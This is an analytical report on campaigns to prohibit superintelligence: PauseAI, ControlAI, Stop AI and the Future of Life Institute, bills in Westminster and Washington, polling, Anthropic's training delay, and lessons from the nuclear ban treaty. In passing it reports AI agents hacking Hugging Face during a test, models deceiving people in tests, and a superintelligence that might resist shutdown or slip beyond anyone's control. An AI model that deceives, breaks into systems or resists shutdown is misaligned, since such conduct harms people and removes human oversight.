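Even sympathetic readers doubt the plan. One points out that companies in the United States and China build frontier AI, and that PauseAI operates in neither country. This reader guesses that a treaty is perhaps three times more likely if American policymakers start it than if Australian ones do, but admits there is no evidence for the number. PauseAI's supporters answer that a proposal from a country outside the rivalry would look less like surrender to either side. That is plausible, and Austria and Mexico played a similar role in the nuclear ban, but no nuclear-armed state joined the resulting treaty. PauseAI's own conditions require political will in several major powers, and it had no organised presence in Asia when it wrote them.

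A reader from CeSIA doubts that public pressure is always necessary. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks, though no visible public campaign had asked for this. PauseAI replied that another administration could undo such a decision just as quickly, whereas a lasting international pause would need voters behind it. It also concedes that governments agreed to restrict human cloning without any strong movement demanding it, but argues that companies and states have far stronger incentives to continue with AI than they had with cloning.

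### Four roles in a movement

PauseAI uses a scheme from Bill Moyer to explain how the different organisations fit together. Moyer, an American organiser who had worked in the civil rights movement and with opponents of nuclear power, argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once, and that it tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

People in the Citizen role treat the concern as normal for sensible people to have. PauseAI puts well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton in this role, along with people who explain AI to the public. Reformers work with institutions, brief politicians and draft policy, and PauseAI puts ControlAI and MIRI in this role. PauseAI sees itself as the Change Agent, which organises concerned people into groups that politicians notice. Rebels use defiance to force an issue onto the public agenda.

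PauseAI also protests, but says it isn't a Rebel. It holds demonstrations to show how many ordinary people care. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI calls the march the largest AI safety protest to date.

Stop AI fits the Rebel role better. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. They hoped to tell a jury that the danger from AI justified the trespass. In September 2025 one of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and other protesters did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. These actions need few people and little money, and they get coverage in newspapers that would ignore a policy paper.

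They also carry a risk for the rest of the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. Da Rui and Fournes think an association with violence could be catastrophic, and promise to publicly disown any group that advocates violence.

Moyer acknowledges that the scheme is a rule of thumb. It also suits an article that asks for donations, because the role it shows to be empty is PauseAI's. The CeSIA reader mostly accepts the division of labour but notes that ControlAI also tries to build public support in several countries. Nobody assigns the roles or steps in if two organisations want to brief the same senator or none wants to work in Asia.

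### How this differs from ICAN

ICAN has a steering group, and all its partners have promised to support one treaty. A politician who meets ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute will hear three different requests. These are compatible, since pausing frontier AI would also stop work on superintelligence, but a politician who wants to do as little as possible can pick the weakest.

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the nearest thing to a common platform, and it lists ControlAI and PauseAI among its 42 endorsing organisations. But a group that supports it has endorsed 33 principles and may care about only a few. In the institute's own polling, the most popular principle was that humanity must stay in control of AI, followed by the principle that companies must not exploit children. The prohibition of superintelligence was not in the top two. An actors' union or a parents'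 group can sincerely support the declaration without ever lobbying for a ban.

Aguirre co-founded a separate group, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than fifty member organisations on four continents and plans to work with middle powers, as ICAN did. Its stated purpose is to make AI "safe, democratized, and fair", and its programme includes designing better AI systems and creating a market for them. Some of this broad reform agenda would continue with or without a ban on superintelligence.

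These campaigns may differ from ICAN partly because they are newer. ICAN took about four years to settle on a single demand, and most of the campaigning against superintelligence began only in 2023. Separate organisations also have advantages, because they can try different methods and one can fail without ending the others. PauseAI, for example, could run out of money without affecting ControlAI's meetings.

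The Future of Life Institute might be able to impose more unity than anyone else, since it gives away more than half of what it spends. ICAN never had that kind of power over its partners. But if a coalition formed around one rich funder, critics could accuse its members of acting for the money.

People from the nuclear field have joined the AI campaigns mostly as individuals. Fihn signed the Statement. Lord Browne, who supports ControlAI, was British defence secretary when the government decided to renew its nuclear-armed submarines and later worked for nuclear disarmament. None of the declaration's endorsers is an organisation that works mainly on disarmament. From the AI side, the Future of Life Institute has given about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, the subject ICAN used to interest distant countries in a ban.

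The closest institutional links concern weapons. *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes a forum in New York that the institute sponsored in September 2026 with the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and six governments. Two months earlier, Nobel laureates and other experts had met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The declaration they adopted, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), recalls that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons and failed to take it. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they asked for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Such a treaty would prohibit only one use of AI, so a country could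 accept it and still build superintelligence.

### Extinction or everything else

Campaigners disagree about how much to talk about extinction. Far more people worry about jobs, children or data centres than about extinction, so a group that wants many supporters has good reason to start with those issues. PauseAI's 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" used fears about employment to draw people's attention to the danger of extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The Australian group tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

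The London march, which PauseAI organised with groups that work on present harms, showed how the message can get lost. One participant, who supports PauseAI and was considering a donation, complained that its speaker never mentioned extinction. This participant also disputed da Rui and Fournes' account of the meeting afterwards, in which people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". According to the participant, people sat at tables and listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. Because this first-hand account contradicts PauseAI's version, the meeting is weak evidence at best that a broad crowd can come round to a narrow demand.

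The institute has broadened its campaign more than the other groups have. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps, which has little to do with superintelligence. Such work wins support in places where talk of extinction would not. But it could also let a government pass a law on chatbots and tell voters that it had dealt with AI.

Another argument concerns PauseAI US, which shares PauseAI's name but is a separate organisation. It has its own leadership and three employees, and sends volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Its director, Holly Elmore, says publicly that working for an AI company is morally wrong, and criticises safety advocates who deal with those companies. One person she criticised for attending a conference with Anthropic employees called her attacks personal and unwarranted, and said they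 made it hard for others to work with her organisation. A colleague of Elmore's defended the moral claim, saying that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise. Another reader found her approach useful and was considering donating because of it.

Da Rui and Fournes mention PauseAI US only to say that it is a separate organisation. Several readers thought this inadequate, because most people will credit or blame each organisation for what the other does. ICAN can expel a partner, and PauseAI can withdraw its brand licence from a chapter. But PauseAI US is not one of its chapters, so PauseAI can only explain the difference or change its own name.

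PauseAI also has less prestige than its allies. The CeSIA reader noticed that the institute's Statement attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people support a pause but do not want to be associated with PauseAI. Fournes's organisation answered that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach more people. It added that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from activists to protect their position in the middle. Both explanations could be true, though the scientists' caution also supports the reader's suspicion.

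### Who would end up in control

The most serious objection to building a mass movement is that somebody else might take it over. A reader passed this objection on from a private discussion without fully endorsing it. The argument is that the campaigners are not very skilled politicians, so if they make millions of people want AI stopped, more skilled people will direct that political force towards their own ends, and most of the supporters will not notice or will not mind.

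The sceptics cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways. On some accounts the railways ended up using it to suppress competition, though historians still argue about how far this was so. For AI, the sceptics imagine that the large companies set up a body to regulate themselves and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel then forbids everyone else's work but exempts the companies' own, perhaps by calling it safety research. The public would think it had won a ban, while a few companies continued towards superintelligence without competitors.

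Some readers replied that any attempt at regulation, including quiet lobbying, could be captured in the same way, so the objection gives no special reason to avoid a movement. One thought that even captured regulation might be less dangerous than an open race, because fewer companies would be competing. The remaining companies might take more care if they felt less hurried, but they would also have a legal monopoly to defend against any later attempt to stop them.

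PauseAI accepts that the danger is real. Its main protection is a demand so specific that people would notice if someone changed it. Chapters may not contradict the federation's founding documents, local groups pass important press enquiries to national or global staff, and the organisation avoids taking sides between parties. It also argues that anger about AI is growing anyway and somebody will organise it. One volunteer described a small test of these defences, in which a member proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter, who knew how companies had used green labels to mislead the public, pointed out how companies might exploit the idea.

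These measures protect PauseAI better than they protect a treaty. Companies that wanted an exception could lobby the officials who write the rules instead of infiltrating PauseAI's chapters. The nuclear ban leaves little room for such lobbying because it forbids the weapons under any circumstances, so nobody has to decide who may build one safely. Under the Statement, somebody would have to certify the scientific consensus, and many of the scientists best qualified to judge work for the companies. A pause has the same weakness if it allows research on safety. Campaigners could reduce this weakness by settling in advance who would decide and barring anyone with a financial interest.

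## What the superintelligence campaigns have achieved

No government had banned superintelligence by early December 2026. The campaigns could point to long lists of signatures, favourable polls, one bill each in London and Washington, and some anxious speeches by heads of government. Some of these results are much stronger evidence of progress than others. A celebrity risks almost nothing by signing a statement, whereas a government that changes policy gives up other options, and a company that stops training a model loses time and money. Changes by governments and companies would matter most, but they are also the hardest to trace to a campaign, because ministers and companies have many other reasons for what they do.

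### Attention and polls

Campaigners have won attention. By September 2026, American politicians were competing over AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed out proposals within a few weeks. Maryland's governor announced a plan to regulate AI, and California's governor signed an order speeding up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. AI was also making news independently of the campaigns. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test.

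Polls show that many people like the idea of a ban when a pollster describes it. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who would wait for proof and people who would never allow it, and few respondents are likely to object to waiting for proof of safety.

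YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025. Sixty per cent supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, but 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Support also varies with the wording of the question. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 2,400 Americans in 2023, 51 per cent said they supported a pause and 25 per cent said they did not. YouGov had tried several other wordings that spring and found support of around 60 per cent. Neither result shows how a ban would fare in a political fight. The survey experiments on the nuclear ban suggest that support would fall once people heard the objections, and opponents of a superintelligence ban have some good ones, such as the fear that China would go ahead anyway.

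People can also support a ban without caring much about it. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI. The rush of proposals in September 2026 suggests that politicians now expect voters to care more. But when the Future of Life Institute polled people on the principles in its 2026 declaration, the ban was not among the two most popular.

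### What a lawmaker's signature shows

A lawmaker who signs a public statement risks more than someone answering a poll, because opponents can quote the statement later. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI says it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. The first figure is about 36 per cent of the second, but this does not necessarily mean that a briefing persuades one politician in three.

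The two counts cover different people, but that conclusion would be wrong even if they covered the same ones. A politician who agrees to spend half an hour on human extinction is probably already curious or worried. Suppose 100 politicians accept a meeting and 36 sign. The briefings added all 36 signatures if none of the 100 would have signed after reading an email, but only 11 if 25 would have, and ControlAI would see the same 36 per cent in both cases.

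The figure could also understate the effect. A politician who refuses to sign may still remember the briefing when a bill comes up, or mention it to a colleague who then signs without being briefed.

ControlAI could learn more about the effect of its meetings with little extra effort, because it has too few staff to meet every politician at once and some must wait anyway. It could email its statement to all of them, choose at random whom to invite first, and three months later compare the share who had signed in the invited group with the share in the group still waiting. The invited group would have to include everyone who declined, because politicians who accept meetings differ from those who don't.

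What a campaign asks for may also affect how many people sign. ControlAI collected more than 100 names in support of binding rules, while a September 2026 letter asking for an outright ban had just over 70. The letter was newer and may have had less time to collect names, so the gap is only weak evidence that some supporters of regulation don't support prohibition.

### The bill in Westminster

In a House of Lords speech in January 2026, before there was a bill to ban superintelligence, a peer asked the government to recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

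On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom, and would create powers to monitor and control AI work. Getting its own text before parliament is a solid achievement for a campaign group.

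Sobel's proposal is not law, however. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way share a few Fridays of debating time and almost never pass without government support. The government refused that support before Sobel spoke. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not rule out narrower measures against national security risks.

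Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included politicians from the main parties, 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government still said that the bill was not the right approach.

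The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November, but MPs seem not to have debated it that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be untrue if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. That description may not be accurate, however, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a debate with the same MP for the evening of 26 October. Lake, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wanted the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence" and regulate the most powerful systems. A debate of this kind lets MPs put pressure on ministers but does not change the law.

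### The bill in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on much else.

The Sanders bill would define a system as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

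The pause would begin at once and cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would affect far more than efforts to build superintelligence. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies building advanced AI would need a charter from the department and its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

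The hardest part of the proposed ban to apply may be its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that these include a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions. Casar presented this as a ban on systems that show such traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because developers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits. This criticism is strong if the traits alone make a system illegal. Campaigners who want to stop companies well before superintelligence might not mind, but they would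 then have to defend a ban on products that people use every day.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to argue that the bill comes from people who do not understand the technology.

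Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and had struggled to agree on far milder rules, and Fortune thought Sanders and Casar's bill was unlikely to pass. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. For now, the bill mainly gives other politicians a specific proposal to support or oppose.

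Canadian lawmakers have also called for a treaty. ControlAI's Canadian lead had briefed nearly a third of their parliament, so the group probably had some influence, but as in Britain, it is hard to tell which lawmakers were persuaded and which already agreed. Only the cabinet can negotiate a treaty.

### World leaders in September 2026

The Sanders bill appeared in a week when AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on Monday that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and leaders including Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed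 for stronger controls.

President Trump, by contrast, rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the assembly, adding that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Burnham spoke a few hours later. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up a single set of global principles and standards for the most advanced AI.

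Aguirre's account of the week mentions no head of government calling for a ban, though he has every reason to report one. Human control is easy to endorse, since few leaders would argue against it. It also leaves room to build superintelligence if someone claims to be able to control it. Aguirre's own demands that week did not include a general ban either. He asked every country for licensing, legal liability, market exclusion for companies that ignore basic safety requirements, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

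### How far British policy moved

A government's response is easiest to observe in Britain, where campaigners have lobbied hard and ministers have had to answer questions in public. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that ministers had to take the possibility seriously (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

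Nine months later the government's answer had barely changed. Lord Goldsmith, who signed the September letter, asked what talks the government was holding with others about international regulation of superintelligence. The reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026) described Britain's existing regulators and research partnerships but mentioned no talks on a prohibition. The same month, Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit it to any of them.

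On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced more concrete measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Britain would extend the use of advanced AI to strengthen government cyber defences, plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and explore hardware for verifying what developers claim about their systems. Ministers were also considering whether a cybersecurity bill already in the Lords should deal with loss of control. Verification hardware could one day help to enforce a ban, but nothing in the statement would stop a company from building a more capable model.

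Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that humans had to stay in control. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces his four principles:

- human control at every level
- openness about risks and incidents
- independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside the companies
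- an effort to make AI do good

ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027.

The letter had asked Burnham to use the G20, and eleven days later he said at the UN that he would. ControlAI could reasonably suspect a connection, but Burnham told the committee that his intervention had come from the government's AI Security Institute, which had just written to him, and from talks with other leaders and AI companies, including Anthropic. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, noted that the principles echoed a recent report by Byrne's own committee. Attackers had also just used AI tools to disrupt the government's pensions and welfare department.

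Burnham's account does not prove that the campaigners had no effect, since a prime minister may prefer to credit scientists even when campaigners have helped, but it is better evidence than the dates alone. The government's refusal of a ban is also informative, because the ban distinguished the campaigners' request from the other advice Burnham was getting, while the part he adopted was one that many others wanted too.

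### Why Anthropic delayed a model

A slowdown by the companies, if campaigners had caused it, would matter more than any speech. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

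Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. His worries also predate most of the campaigning, since he and the heads of other leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Direct pressure had failed before. The laboratories ignored the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic kept training models after a protester went on hunger strike outside its offices in 2025.

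Campaigners may have had a less direct influence. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled people, some of whom now publicly support a ban. If campaigners helped change these people's minds, they may have put pressure on managers through them. Public concern may also have made a delay look responsible when it might once have looked weak. Anthropic's public explanation is not enough to establish whether either consideration came up, but internal messages could show this.

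Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic. The company alone decides when to end the pause.

Company leaders are likewise asking governments for less than a prohibition. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council in September. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, all of which are compatible with building superintelligence.

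### Earlier protests against technologies

The campaigns are too new to have a long-term record, so some supporters look to history. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, examined six kinds of technology that governments or scientists restrained after public opposition. For each outcome, Harrison estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to its probability. An estimate of 40 could mean that protests raised the probability from 30 to 70 per cent.

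| Technology | Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Harvard drops its SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
| Geoengineering | British researchers drop the SPICE experiment | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan moves towards a freeze in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Nuclear weapons | The superpowers sign the treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up the arsenal it inherited | 5–15 |
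| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandons its weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Britain tightens its climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | Germany closes its reactors between 2011 and 2023 | 10–30 |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Some countries ban them in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| CFCs | Governments agree stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Genetically modified crops | Europe stops approving new ones in the late 1990s | 30–50 |

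Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case, apart from a longer separate study of the crops. The ranges are therefore informed guesses, and nobody can check them against a world without the protests. In an earlier version of the estimates, Harrison assumed that protest had made each outcome certain, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain.

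A bigger problem is that Harrison looked for technologies that somebody had restrained, and so left out protests that achieved nothing. The list can show that restraint is possible despite powerful interests, but not how often protesters win.

Harvard's SCoPEx experiment is the clearest case of a campaign influencing a decision, though it is also one of the cases least like AI. The experiment would have prepared for tests of spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote a public letter opposing a trial flight in Sweden. Within weeks, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The timing makes it fairly clear that the letter influenced the decision, but a university can drop one experiment far more easily than a company can drop its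 whole business.

Genetically modified crops are a closer parallel to superintelligence. Large companies expected large profits from them, yet European opinion turned against the crops within about three years, without a disaster to prompt it. Protesters talked less about risk than about injustice, and they targeted particular companies, above all Monsanto. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, so a rich industry can still lose in some places. But European governments could refuse the crops without fearing that the United States would gain a military advantage by growing them.

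DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, came to support international limits on them partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell in place of their best models, so campaigners may not win similar support from them.

### Better evidence on protest

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to separate the effect of protests from the conditions that produced them. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some places. Rain on one day has little to do with a district's politics, so comparing rainy and dry places is much like running an experiment. Dry places had bigger rallies, stronger local groups afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively.

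That result supports PauseAI's belief that local groups matter, since one well-attended day had effects more than a year later. But the Tea Party had a major political party ready to benefit. Concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, which makes allies easier to find but leaves voters without an obvious way to reward those allies.

Violence seems to harm a movement's cause. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) finds that peaceful black-led protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic share of the white vote in nearby American counties, while violent ones lowered it, perhaps by enough to make the Democrats lose the 1968 presidential election. This is a good reason for PauseAI to promise to disown any group that advocates violence.

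The evidence on nonviolent disruption is more mixed. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, found that people identified less with movements that used extreme tactics such as blocking roads, even though those tactics attract publicity. In other experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group's tactics could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

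A real protest produced a similar pattern in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and found that those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. Support for climate policies did not rise. If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI or ControlAI recruit without making a ban more popular. But most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth long before the motorway protests, while few have heard of any group that campaigns against superintelligence.

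### Opposition and money

There is little sign that the campaigns have caused a backlash by making Trump or his supporters more hostile than they already were. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but he had been treating AI as a race with China well before Sanders proposed a ban. The closest thing to retaliation came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute said that OpenAI had subpoenaed it for criticising the industry. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding opponents of its corporate restructuring.

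The industry's political spending also began before the campaign for a ban became prominent. In August 2025, two months before the Statement on Superintelligence, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. The law would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which fell far short of prohibiting superintelligence. If a modest disclosure law can attract that much money, a serious attempt at prohibition would probably attract more.

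AI companies do not all fund the same political causes, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift may help elect people who would listen to campaigners, but it also gives a company building frontier AI more say over which safeguards those candidates propose.

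## Which parts of the nuclear-ban strategy carry over to superintelligence

Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear weapons, but mostly to learn from what governments did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The four subjects they deal with are the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules, not campaigning.

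Campaigners have their own reasons to look at ICAN. Miller (2024), in *Towards a Global Nuclear Ban Treaty*, credits it with mobilising collective action against an "international existential risk". Campaigners see superintelligence as such a risk too. The Future of Life Institute's leaders praised ICAN as an example in 2017, and Fihn signed the institute's Statement in 2025. These links do not show which of ICAN's methods would work again. The judgements below on each method are inferences from the earlier campaigns, except where an argument is attributed to someone.

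McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that critics see nuclear analogies as a distraction from what is new about AI. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### One demand

ICAN's demand could unite groups that agreed on little else because it was short and everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was. A demand to ban superintelligence is just as short, and it has attracted an equally varied group of supporters. But nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a treaty would have to define one before it exists.

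MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a system for that, so the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to establish how much computation the developer used.

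The campaign's public demand would then differ from the legal rule it proposed. ICAN's opponents could argue about what counted as "assisting" a nuclear-armed ally, but not about what a warhead was. Campaigners against superintelligence would have to defend a numerical limit and explain why it also stops systems that fall far short of superintelligence. Critics have already made a similar complaint about Senator Sanders's bill.

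Unlike ICAN's demand, a demand to prohibit superintelligence also has to say when the ban would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at several arms control and environmental treaties, including the TPNW, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Under the Statement, a ban would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" and public support. Finke points out that governments could disagree with a council of experts about which risks matter, and that companies would work hard to satisfy any condition whether or not AI had become safe. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. A campaign could adopt this proposal and keep its slogan, but it would have to trust an organisation that doesn't exist yet.

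### Harm without victims

The humanitarian argument worked because ICAN's allies could document the harm and show that it would cross borders. If the fears about superintelligence are justified, its harm would also cross borders, killing people in Ghana as surely as people in California. But campaigners can't document that harm, because superintelligence has had no victims and extinction would leave no survivors to testify. Doctors could predict what blinding lasers would do to people, but nobody can explain in similar detail how a superintelligence would kill everyone.

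Campaigners rely on expert opinion instead. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that many specialists are worried, but their estimates are guesses about an event that has never happened. ICAN's famine projections were also uncertain, but they were based on known physics and the experience of two bombed cities.

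The session on nuclear near misses at Nayarit may be a better model, because AI has had incidents of its own, such as the hacking of Hugging Face. Engineers can investigate these incidents, and diplomats can understand them. They show that developers sometimes lose control of current systems, but it takes a further argument to show that AI could cause extinction.

Superintelligence also poses an unfamiliar kind of danger. A nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", according to a commentary published by RUSI, a defence institute in London, since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Officials are used to asking who controls a weapon and whom it threatens. With superintelligence, they would have to consider that nobody might control it, not even the country that built it.

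One part of the humanitarian argument does not depend on there being victims. ICAN's allies said that states without nuclear weapons had a right to discuss them because they shared the risk. A government can likewise object that a few foreign companies are risking its citizens' lives without asking, even if it thinks the risk is small. This is probably the strongest version of the humanitarian argument when applied to AI, and small countries can make it as effectively as large ones.

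### A forum without a veto

States without nuclear weapons were willing to write a ban in the General Assembly because they had almost nothing to give up and many of them were angry about broken promises under the NPT.

Most states do not build frontier AI, just as most do not have nuclear weapons, so a vote on a ban could look similar. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classes 71 per cent of states as supporters of the TPNW, including all 54 in Africa, and three quarters of the opposing states are in Europe. But states without frontier AI would not have the same grievance, since the United States and China never promised to give up advanced AI.

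A ban on superintelligence would also require its members to give up potential economic gains. Nuclear weapons have no civilian market, whereas governments everywhere hope that AI will make their countries richer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast that continued scaling would probably bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". They add that sceptics expect much less, because new ideas still have to go through manufacturing and procurement. Even a fraction of that progress would matter to a poor country, which might suspect that a ban would keep it poor.

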